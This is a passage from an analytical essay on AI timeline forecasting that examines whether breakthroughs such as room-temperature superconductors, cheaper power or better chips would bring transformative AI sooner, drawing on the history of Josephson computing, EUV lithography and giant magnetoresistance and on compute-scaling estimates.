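Some readers thought the essay's later estimates didn't fully assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. The essay gives war a 30 percent chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips were made. But the earlier steps include an enormous expansion of chip production, and some of the new factories would surely be outside Taiwan. A depression also seems less likely to stop investment in AI if AI is already close to doing most human work. Sanders accepted that the Taiwan estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are now.

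### Steps that help without being required

The argument's first premise depends on every step being required, but several steps on the list are better described as helpful. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips an AI needs, and cheaper chips make up for less efficient algorithms. A very capable AI might do useful work with existing robots, while a weaker one would need better robots than anyone has built. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for the trade-off between algorithms and chips in their cost step, but they still multiply that step's probability by separate probabilities for algorithms, learning, robots and chip production.

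When several inputs add up to a total, multiplying their probabilities can make success look much less likely than it is. If five independent quantities are each symmetrically distributed around their averages, their sum has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its own average, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32. A forecaster who treats progress in five areas as five separate requirements is calculating the chance that all five succeed, when the chance that their total is high enough may be closer to what matters. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the calculation still requires success in every area.

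The essay suggests that readers who think a step is unnecessary set its probability to 100 percent. Doing that for fast learning and for robots raises the overall probability to only 1.7 percent. The essay is right that readers have to change many of its estimates to reach 10 percent.

A more damaging objection is that the five derailments are all events that could slow AI down. The list includes none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that makes the missing discoveries. If each of those three had an independent 5 percent chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise arrive later, the estimated probability of AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would rise to 3.3 percent.

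A model that multiplies only by things that can go wrong will tend to give too low a probability. The essay's defenders can answer that a boom won't make up for a thirty-year delay, and AGI usually would be very late if the essay's first five estimates are right. But omitting a few small things that could go right can matter more than all ten of the essay's numbers.

A single discovery also affects the date differently if the steps are helpful but not required. If AI arrives when the combined progress in several areas reaches some total, an advance in any of them brings the date forward a little, whereas under the maximum model most advances don't change it. So someone who thinks the inputs are good substitutes for each other should expect a superconductor to have a modest effect on the date, almost regardless of what else is missing.

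### Steps that share a cause

The third premise, that the steps' arrival times are largely independent, is the weakest of the five. The same investors fund algorithms, chips, power stations and robots, so if they lose confidence, all of these slow down together.

In the example with five steps and uncertain funding, the chance of success was 30 percent. A discovery that completes one step but is unrelated to funding raises it to 33 percent. Guaranteeing continued funding instead raises it to 59 percent.

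For readers who think that some steps will succeed or fail together, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the rest to 100 percent. If the first five steps all move together, only the 16 percent remains, and the total becomes 6 percent. If the five derailments also move together, the total is 11 percent. Complete dependence is the extreme case, since good algorithms don't guarantee good robots. Still, the assumption about dependence changes the total by a factor of up to 28, compared with a factor of six for making the cost step certain.

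A shared cause has a similar effect on dates. The ten equal steps in the last section had an expected wait of 29.3 years, and completing one of them saved one year. A shared cause that sped up all ten steps by 3.5 percent would also save one year, and one that doubled their speed would halve the wait to 14.6 years.

### AI research as a shared cause

AI that does research is the most important candidate for such an accelerator because it could improve algorithms, design chips and robots, and help plan factories. There is now some evidence that research on AI itself has sped up.

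In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first large stage of training. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation and data, would suggest a slowdown. However, the figures come from one company and one stage of training, and they don't separate the contribution of AI doing research from that of people, money and chips.

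In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI research ability more directly. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

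The result bears on one reason Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for doubting that early AGI would speed things up much. They argued that the world already has millions of clever people who don't work on AI or chips, so the limit on research must be willingness to spend, and more minds wouldn't remove it. But if an AI gets the same result from less than half the computation, a laboratory with a fixed budget can do more than twice as many useful experiments, so better judgement can partly substitute for money.

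Their other main reason was that some earlier technologies helped to improve themselves, but too weakly to set off an explosion. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fueled them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1 percent a year in the 1700s. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, but the number of transistors on a chip did not jump suddenly when they began.

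These examples are a good reason not to assume that feedback must run away. They are weaker evidence about a technology that can choose experiments as well as do the calculations, since chip design software always left the choice to engineers. But *TasteVal* covers only eight research problems, far from the full list of steps, and does not measure how fast anyone can build a power station. Chip factories take three to five years to construct, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. If a technology speeds up work on algorithms much sooner than it speeds up construction, the steps are only partly correlated.

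### Organizations as the slow step

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when its answers are easy to check and what it can do on open-ended tasks.

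Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer two supporting examples. When factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the larger gains came only after people redesigned the factory around electric power. Remote work made about as much business sense in 2019 as in 2023, but companies didn't reconsider their habits until the pandemic forced them to.

Someone who expects faster change could reply that new companies have no old habits to unlearn, and that AI can help with reorganization as well as research. Nobody has yet measured how much it helps. The disagreement matters more for forecasts of transformative AI than for forecasts of AGI, because by definition AI is transformative only if organizations adopt it.

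The ten-step model can show how much this matters. Suppose AI research speeds up nine steps and has no effect on the tenth.

| Change to the ten steps | Expected wait | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 years | |
| One step completed today | 28.3 years | 1.0 year |
| All ten go 10 percent faster | 26.6 years | 2.7 years |
| All ten go twice as fast | 14.6 years | 14.6 years |
| Nine go twice as fast, one is unchanged | 17.0 years | 12.3 years |
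| Nine go ten times as fast, one is unchanged | 10.4 years | 18.9 years |

An accelerator that speeds up all but one of the ten steps still saves far more time than completing any single step. But once nine steps go ten times as fast, almost all of the remaining wait comes from the tenth, which still takes 10 years on average, so speeding up the other nine further could save less than half a year.

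In that situation, completing the tenth step would cut the expected wait from 10.4 years to 2.8, compared with a saving of only one year when every step moved at the old speed. If the slow step is organizational change, a superconductor would do little to speed it up. If it is the supply of electricity or computing hardware, fast AI research makes the right physics result more valuable, provided industry can use it quickly enough.

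## How long a laboratory result takes to reach computer chips

The argument's fifth premise is that a physics result takes years to become usable. One of the fastest cases on record, a magnetic effect used to read computer disks, took nine years to get from the laboratory into a product. New kinds of computer chip have taken decades or never arrived. If transformative AI is only a few years away, a discovery made today will probably come too late to bring it forward, unless AI itself speeds up the work of turning the discovery into a product.

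### From a measured effect to a data centre

A new conductor must pass through many stages before it can help train an AI model. Other laboratories must first replicate the effect, which is where LK-99 failed. Chemists then need a form of the material that stays stable and survives the heat of chip manufacturing. Engineers have to make a single working device from it, join many devices into circuits, and build memory that supplies those circuits with data fast enough. After that, manufacturers need a process that makes millions of nearly identical parts, designers need software that predicts how the parts will behave, and someone has to pay for a factory.

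Most of the delays add up, because nobody can build a memory without a working device, or a factory without a settled process, though some of the work can overlap. According to *The commercialization of graphene electronics* (2024), new materials typically take decades to have a commercial impact, partly because companies won't invest in production until they understand the technical risks.

### Why a superconductor is not a switch

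A superconductor on its own is only a very good wire. A computer also needs switches, in which one electrical signal turns another on or off. In ordinary chips, these switches are silicon transistors.

The main superconducting switch is the Josephson junction, based on an effect that Brian Josephson predicted in 1962 as a graduate student at Cambridge. It consists of two superconductors separated by a thin insulator. Electrons in a superconductor travel in pairs, and if the insulator is thin enough, the pairs pass through it without resistance. *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) explains how engineers use the junction for logic. Normally there is no voltage across it, which represents 0. A small magnetic field or a little extra current makes the junction resistive, and the resulting voltage represents 1.

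By 1986 junctions could switch in less than 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). They used a few microwatts each, about a thousandth of what semiconductor devices needed. But a junction that has switched to 1 stays there until the current stops, so the power supply has to reset the whole chip after every step. If the supply changes too quickly, some junctions fail to reset, a fault called punch-through. Hayakawa wrote that to make punch-through rare enough, each change in the supply had to take more than 600 picoseconds, which is more than 60 times as long as the switching.

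Another difficulty is the insulator, which was less than a nanometre thick in one junction from Hayakawa's laboratory. Silicon readily grows a good insulating oxide, but most superconductors don't, so whoever discovers a new superconductor must also find an insulator that will form an even layer on it. Random thermal energy is also about 70 times greater at room temperature than at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of the liquid helium that cools most of these circuits. A room-temperature junction would therefore need roughly 70 times as much energy per switch to be equally safe from accidental switching. It would need no refrigerator, but it would lose much of its advantage over a transistor.

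Superconducting wires avoid most of these problems. They need no insulating barrier and no reset, and they can join silicon chips that companies already know how to design. This is another reason to expect, as Nvidia's Sam Stanwyck did, that a computer's connections would benefit first. The potential benefit is also large. According to Hayakawa, signals crossing the wiring took up more than 40 percent of each processing cycle in the computers of the 1980s. Engineers could shorten those wires by packing the devices closer together, but only if the devices gave off less heat.

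### Forty years of high-temperature superconductors

Before 1986, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and the accepted theory seemed to set a limit near 30 kelvin. In 1986 a copper oxide compound superconducted at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 another, yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO), did so at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts that 58-kelvin jump as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. YBCO can also be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than liquid helium.

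Its uses have nevertheless remained specialised. Engineers have put YBCO and its close relatives into radio filters for mobile phone networks, short stretches of power cable, and magnets for experimental fusion machines. The material is a brittle ceramic, and current flows poorly between misaligned crystal grains. To make a long wire, manufacturers have to grow a thin, aligned layer on metal tape. Stanwyck told The Decoder that copper oxide superconductors are used less because they are tricky to work with.

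The companies now developing superconducting chips mostly use niobium and its compounds, which must be kept within about 15 degrees of absolute zero. One of them, niobium nitride, set the record for the highest superconducting temperature in 1941. Hayakawa preferred it because it forms good films below 300 °C, its surface doesn't react easily, and junctions made from it can survive the several hundred degrees of normal chip processing. A jump in the temperature record equal to 140 years of earlier progress therefore did little for computer chips, because temperature was not the main obstacle.

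After 1987 the record rose quickly, and a mercury-based copper oxide reached 133 kelvin in 1993. Nobody beat that at ordinary pressure until March 2026, when *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reported 151 kelvin in the same material. The University of Houston team squeezed crystals between diamonds at 100,000 to 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, which raises the critical temperature. They then cooled the crystals to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly released the pressure. Most of the improvement remained, probably because strain or defects in the crystal preserved it. The record rose 18 kelvin in 33 years, or 0.55 kelvin a year, which is not much faster than the pace before 1986.

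The samples were about a tenth of a millimetre across. The improved state is also fragile. One sample kept it for at least three days at 77 kelvin, with a slight decline. In another, the critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after the crystal warmed to room temperature, and to about 140 kelvin after the team took it out of the press. One run showed signs of a critical temperature of 172 kelvin, but Deng and colleagues could not repeat it.

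One of the project's funders, quoted in SciTechDaily, puts the remaining gap to room temperature at about 140 °C. Closing that gap would not be enough if the new state still decayed when warm, because a chip has to survive manufacturing and years of use.

### The computer that IBM abandoned

IBM tried twice to build a superconducting computer. The first attempt used the cryotron, which the MIT engineer Dudley Buck presented in 1955. It is a superconducting wire with another wound around it, and the outer wire's magnetic field switches off the inner wire's superconductivity. About 100 people were working on the project by the end of 1956. According to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012), some cryotrons switched up to 100 times more slowly than expected, and as late as 1962 the team could get good yields only from circuits of about 30 cryotrons. IBM gave up in early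 1965. Gallagher and colleagues believe fabrication was never mature enough when the important decisions were made.

The second attempt began in 1964, when IBM's Juri Matisoo started making Josephson junctions, partly with equipment left over from the cryotron project. Mody (2016) describes how Matisoo's project grew in *Between research and development*. By 1966 Matisoo had a junction that switched in less than a nanosecond. The US National Security Agency, which wanted a faster computer for breaking Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost. In the early 1980s the project employed around 125 people and cost $20 million a year.

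In 1980 IBM asked a team under the physicist Emerson Pugh to compare Josephson chips with silicon as it might develop over the next 15 years. The team estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel the project, but one of the three, Joseph Logue, persuaded management to let him run it for two more years. He built a small production line to find out what would go wrong in manufacturing. Pugh's second study was much less favourable, because preventing punch-through would reduce the chips' top speed, the memory cells would be hard to shrink, and silicon had kept improving. IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983.

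Memory was especially difficult. Three years later, according to Hayakawa, neither IBM nor the Japanese company NTT had built a fully working Josephson memory of even one kilobit.

Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory went further and built a complete prototype computer from four chips and 26,000 junctions. Tech Monitor reported that it carried out a billion instructions a second on a fraction of the usual power. But the Japanese government's programme also ended in 1989, because silicon had improved too fast for superconducting computers to catch up. Even a new technology that passes every technical test can therefore fail if the old one improves enough while the new one is being developed.

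Improvements in silicon are less of a threat to a new material today because they come more slowly than they did in the 1980s. Mody connects the revival of interest in Josephson computing to that slowdown.

### Starting again behind silicon

A related argument is that a new material would start far behind silicon. Manufacturers have spent more than sixty years learning to pack silicon transistors closer together. The first integrated circuits in another material would resemble those of the 1970s. They would improve faster than silicon did, but would still need years or decades to catch up while silicon kept improving. The Josephson circuits of 1986 fit this description. The best circuit from Hayakawa's laboratory was a multiplier with 650 logic gates, whose smallest features were 2.5 micrometres wide, about the size of those on silicon chips in the late 1970s.

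More recent work suggests that the starting point need not be so low. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has made superconducting wires 30 nanometres wide and junctions 150 nanometres across, according to the Finnish magazine ETN's *Suprajohtava piiri voi ratkaista CMOSin teho-ongelman*. Its process allows 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, about the transistor density of Intel's 1997 Pentium II processor. Imec avoided repeating silicon's first decades of development by using existing silicon manufacturing tools and the large wafers that modern factories handle.

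Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 2,600 times as many transistors per square centimetre as superconducting chips have junctions. If the density of superconducting chips doubled every year and that of silicon every two years, superconducting chips would catch up in about 23 years, or 11 if silicon stopped improving. They may not need to match silicon's density, however, because junctions switch faster and waste less energy than transistors. ETN reports that imec thinks the technology could be up to 100 times as energy-efficient as silicon.

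### Slow cases and a fast one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses very short-wavelength light to print fine patterns on silicon, and chipmakers now use it for all the most advanced AI chips. Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT presented the first results in 1986, and his audience seemed not to believe them. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) also describes a 1986 American proposal whose reviewers thought silicon circuits would never need features as small as a tenth of a micrometre.

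The Dutch company ASML began its own EUV programme in 1997. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's account of the project, dates the first prototype machines to 2006, the first production machine to 2013 and the first product containing EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, to 2019. ASML's Jos Benschop had predicted volume production by 2006.

The light source was the worst problem. A laser has to hit 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, to make a plasma that emits light of the right wavelength. Air absorbs that light, so the process has to run in a vacuum. Once the machines worked, chipmakers still had to adapt their masks (the templates for the patterns), light-sensitive chemicals and design software. All this took 33 years, even though the technology didn't replace the silicon transistor.

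Researchers isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and many expected it to transform microelectronics. It has been slower to reach chips than they hoped. RWTH Aachen University's *Graphene in microelectronics* (2025) reports that a European pilot line had completed two trial runs of wafers carrying graphene devices by May 2025. Electronics360's *Paragraf produces first 6-inch graphene wafer* (2025) describes the British company's first 6-inch wafer of graphene transistors, announced that December. The most advanced silicon factories use 12-inch wafers.

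Giant magnetoresistance is an example of a fast path from laboratory to product. It is a large change in a material's electrical resistance in response to a small magnetic change, which makes it ideal for reading data from a magnetic disk. Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg discovered it independently in 1988. Scranton, who led IBM's work on disk heads, recalls in *IBM Deskstar 16GP (14GXP)* (2012) that the original demonstration had little commercial value. It needed extremely strong magnetic fields, a temperature of about −267 °C and a production method unsuited to mass manufacture. By 1990 an IBM team had designed a sensor that needed none of these. On 24 December 1997, IBM approved the first disk drive containing such a sensor for shipment, and by 2000 every new drive had one.

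The main reason for this speed was that the sensor fitted an existing product. IBM had sold disk drives with an older kind of magnetoresistive sensor since 1990, and the new one was built in a very similar way, so the manufacturer could keep the rest of the drive and customers didn't have to change anything. IBM also needed the new sensor, because its engineers decided in late 1996 that the older one could not keep up with the growth in storage density, and they had only one candidate to replace it. They put it first in an expensive drive with low sales, so the factory could meet demand even if many of the parts were faulty. Even so, tests just after the product announcement suggested that the sensors would wear out, and engineers spent two months establishing that the loss of sensitivity would stop at about 15 percent.

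| Technology | Laboratory result | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant magnetoresistance in disk drives | 1988 | First product, 1997 | 9 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | First product, 2019 | 33 years |
| Graphene transistors | 2004 | First 6-inch wafer from Paragraf, 2025 | 21 years so far |
| Josephson junctions for AI | 1966 | Demonstration chips, 2026 | 60 years so far |

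The average of these figures is a poor forecast because they come from well-known cases rather than a random sample, and the unfinished ones may never lead to a mass-market product. The figures also depend partly on which starting date is chosen. Tunnelling magnetoresistance, a related effect, later replaced giant magnetoresistance in the same part of the disk drive, but that took 30 years if the count starts from an IBM physicist's prediction in 1974. Fitting into an existing product clearly helps a new device, but the device still has to be ready for use.

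By this standard, a room-temperature superconductor would reach data centres soonest by replacing some of their existing wiring. Using it to replace the transistor would require new circuits, memory and design software, and would probably take decades.

### Superconducting and optical chips in 2025 and 2026

Superconducting AI chips are still at the demonstration stage. Snowcap Compute, a Californian start-up, raised $23 million in June 2025 to develop them. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that the company believes its chips will deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing ones, even after counting the energy used for cooling. Snowcap had not yet made its first basic chip at the time. It planned to do so by the end of 2026, with full systems to follow.

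Another company, Great Sky, has run a small neural network on a superconducting chip whose parts communicate by light. In October 2026, Great Sky and Brookhaven National Laboratory announced that the chip had analysed data from a fusion experiment. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) says that the chip kept up with a million samples a second, and that the team plans to show a network ten times larger in early 2027. Great Sky's staff have been developing the technology for more than a decade, according to Business News This Week's *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*. The chip could be valuable for the very fast responses needed to control fusion reactors, but this is far from training a large AI model.

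Superconducting logic may find an easier first market in quantum computers than in data centres, because many quantum computers already operate close to absolute zero. A data centre that switched from silicon would have to add refrigeration. In March 2026 SEEQC reported controlling a five-qubit quantum processor with superconducting logic housed in the same refrigerator.

Optical technology has advanced furthest in moving data. Optical fibres already link machines in data centres, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with optical components built in beside the switching chip. These products work with existing AI chips, while a processor that calculates with light has to compete with those chips.

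### Comparing the delay with the forecast

Suppose someone expects transformative AI in five years, and a superconductor discovered today would take ten years to reach data centres. The discovery can't bring the date forward, because transformative AI would arrive while engineers were still developing the material.

The earlier example of a material found eight years sooner doesn't apply here, because it assumed that AI couldn't arrive without the material. Anyone who expects AI in five years already assumes that AI can arrive without it, since an undiscovered material couldn't be ready by then.

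Most forecasts give some probability to late dates, and the superconductor could still matter if AI arrives late. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that AI arrives in 5 years and a 40 percent chance that it takes 30. The expected wait is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 years. Suppose also that hardware causes the delay in a quarter of the 30-year cases, and that the superconductor would cut the wait in those cases to 15 years. That gives a 10 percent chance of saving 15 years, so the expected wait falls by a year and a half. The median stays at 5 years.

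AI could change this result by shortening the delay, but would probably speed up some stages much more than others. Suppose the ten years consist of four years of research and design, three of testing and improving the manufacturing process, and three of building a factory, one after another. If AI did the research and design ten times as fast, the delay would fall to 6.4 years, still too long to affect a date five years away. If AI also halved the time for testing and process improvement, the delay would be 4.9 years, and the material would arrive just before the forecast date. To shorten the delay much further, AI would have to speed up construction as well.

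The AI would also have to be available near the start of the process. If it appeared only in the fourth year, the slow early work would already have used up most of the time before the forecast date. An AI that could compress a decade of chip development into two or three years might also be close to transforming the economy on existing hardware. The new material could then still speed up the spread of AI through the economy, but it would have done little to help build that AI.

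## How much AI would gain from better hardware or cheaper power

Once data centres are using a discovery, its effect on AI depends on how much more computation it lets companies do. At the rate AI is now improving, free electricity would add about a week of progress, and chips that did ten times as much work per dollar would add about seven months. But those figures assume that companies can buy as much of every input as they can afford. When one input is scarce, a discovery that supplies more of it can help far more than that input's share of costs suggests, while a discovery that supplies something else may not help at all.

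### Turning a jump in computing into months

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years. A discovery that multiplies the computation a dollar buys by F takes a company with an unchanged budget straight to the point it would otherwise have reached when gᵗ = F. The discovery is therefore worth

ln F / ln g years.

Training computation was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models. That makes g = 4. Suppose electricity is 5 percent of the cost of computing and a discovery makes it free. The same work then costs 95 percent as much, so F = 1/0.95 = 1.053, and the discovery is worth 0.051/1.386 = 0.037 years of growth, or about two weeks. A tenfold gain in computation per dollar is worth 2.303/1.386 = 1.66 years, or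 about 20 months.

Five percent is a realistic figure for the models of that period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put energy at 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a leading model, and hardware at 47 to 64 percent. Energy's share is similar today. Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt American data centre that pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71 percent of capacity and needs 14 percent extra power for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion.

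Effective compute now grows much faster than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for the additional yearly gain in effective compute from better algorithms and data, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two rates gives a central value for g of 50, and a range from 10 to 250.

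| Yearly growth in effective compute | Free electricity (7 percent of cost) | Twice the computation per dollar | Ten times the computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 19 days | 6 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 12 days | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 7 days | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| 250-fold | 5 days | 1.5 months | 5 months |

The computation AI chips provide per dollar has been rising by 49 percent a year. A tenfold jump would equal nearly six years of that improvement but only about seven months of progress in AI, because companies are also buying more chips, training for longer and improving their algorithms.

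The value of g could rise or fall. One sign that it has risen is that pretraining loss is falling faster. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the improvement is recent. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

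But g could also fall. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's total has tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together kept up that pace, their share of the total would rise from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. If training budgets also stopped rising, so that computation grew only as fast as chips improved, and software progress fell to twofold a year, g would be about 3. A tenfold jump would then save 25 months. Hardware discoveries therefore save the most time in futures where AI arrives late, so they move the mean arrival date more than the median.

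The formula may also understate the value of better hardware, because some algorithms work better at larger scale. One set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. If that pattern held for today's models, a tenfold jump in computation would be worth about ten months instead of seven. But the experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than real training runs.

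Unlike a single jump, a discovery that made chips improve faster every year would save more time the longer the wait for transformative AI. If computation per dollar doubled each year instead of growing by 49 percent, a ten-year wait would shrink by about eight months, slightly more than a tenfold jump would save. A two-year wait would shrink by less than two months.

### How far computation sets the pace

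The formula holds only if more computation speeds up AI progress, and AI researchers have roughly estimated how much it does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them how halving each of five inputs would have affected AI progress over the previous decade: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. On average, they thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress the least.

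However, the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, which is evidence against the view that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress. A suspiciously large number of people answered 0 or 100 percent, so some may have misunderstood the question.

In an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2 percent of participants expected unlimited computation to at least double the rate of progress. Doubling the rate would halve the remaining wait, a larger effect than any in the table. But the formula gives an infinite saving for unlimited computation, while nearly half of the participants didn't expect the rate even to double, presumably because they thought something else would soon limit progress.

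### Gains that reach only part of the system

Most discoveries improve only part of a computer. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain for the whole. If a fraction p of the time, cost or energy goes to one part, and a discovery makes that part s times better, the whole improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

When a discovery lowers only a share p of total cost, the overall gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however much cheaper that share becomes. If electricity is 7 percent of cost, even free electricity would yield a gain of only 1/0.93 ≈ 1.075.

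The law also limits the gain from more efficient chips. For every watt that AI chips use, Epoch AI allows another 1.5 watts for the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, so the chips account for 40 percent of the power. Snowcap Compute hopes its superconducting chips will do 25 times as much work per watt. If nothing else in the data centre changed, the same power supply would support 1/(0.6 + 0.4/25) = 1.62 times as much computation. Chips that used no power at all would raise that only to 1.67 times. In practice, chips that gave off less heat would also need less cooling, and if the power used by all the other equipment fell by the same factor as the chips' power, the same supply would support 25 times as much computation.

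Amdahl's law adds up the time spent on each part of a task, but a computer can often do two parts at once, and its speed then depends on whichever takes longer. In the same way, the slowest of several parallel steps sets the date of transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example in which 72 Nvidia chips run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, for users who send prompts of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and get answers of 1,000. Reading the prompts is mostly arithmetic, while writing the answers is mostly fetching data from memory, because the chips must read the model's weights again for each new token.

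For a batch of B users, the arithmetic takes about 1.5B milliseconds and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. With 400 users, that is 600 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1,069 of data movement, so faster arithmetic would save no time. In very large batches, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement, but even making it ten times as fast could at most triple output, because data movement would then be the limit.

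According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Computing capacity is therefore an imperfect guide to what AI companies can do with their chips.

### When a cheap input is the scarce one

More electricity could be valuable even though electricity is a small share of the bill. Suppose a company has a grid connection for 100 megawatts and enough chips to use 200. Halving the price of electricity would cut the company's costs by 3.5 percent but wouldn't let it switch on the idle chips. A second 100-megawatt connection at the ordinary price would double its computation, which is equal to about two months of growth at the central rate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* includes the same caution about its own low figure for energy.

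Epoch AI's 2024 study, which estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 given four possible limits, shows how this could happen on a national scale. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run would need about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 and 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to train. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The largest run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts.

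The obstacle to getting more power was time. New transmission lines took about ten years, connecting a power plant to the grid took an average of five, and large transformers could take two years to arrive. Paying for the power looked easy, since building and running gas plants for the chips of 2024 would have added about 20 percent to the cost of the hardware, rising to 40 percent by 2030.

The other limits were chip supply, data supply, and latency. Latency is a limit because a model learns through a long sequence of updates, and each update takes a minimum time no matter how many chips a company has.

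| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ |

The middle figure for chips is Epoch AI's median, and the other middle figures are midpoints on a logarithmic scale. If these middle figures were exactly right, unlimited power would have let the largest training run be 4.5 times as big before the supply of chips limited it. At fourfold growth a year, that increase takes 13 months. Unlimited power and chips together would have allowed another year of growth before data became the limit. Unlimited chips alone would have made no difference, because power would still have been the limit.

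The ranges also overlap, so if the power limit had turned out near the top of its range and the chip limit near the bottom, even unlimited power would not have helped. The fourth premise is therefore roughly right about a discovery that removes one limit, but the benefit depends on how much higher the next limit is.

A calculator on a Stanford course page applies the same idea to growth rates. It assumes that the supply of AI computing grows only as fast as its slowest input. With the default settings, the slowest input is energy, at 15 percent a year, followed by memory bandwidth at 28 percent, so unlimited energy would raise growth in supply from 15 to 28 percent. This assumption is too strict in the short run, because a slow-growing input doesn't limit supply while there is some to spare, and because AI can take power from other users. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter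 has in fact grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### What is scarce in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update, still found that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed chip or energy shortages, nervous investors and tight regulation among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. In 2026, the most severe shortage is of chips.

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) identify two main causes of the shortage. The first is that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, lacks capacity for 3-nanometre chips. They expected AI to use just under 60 percent of that capacity in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more machines, and they didn't expect it to catch up with demand for two years. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up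 to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more.

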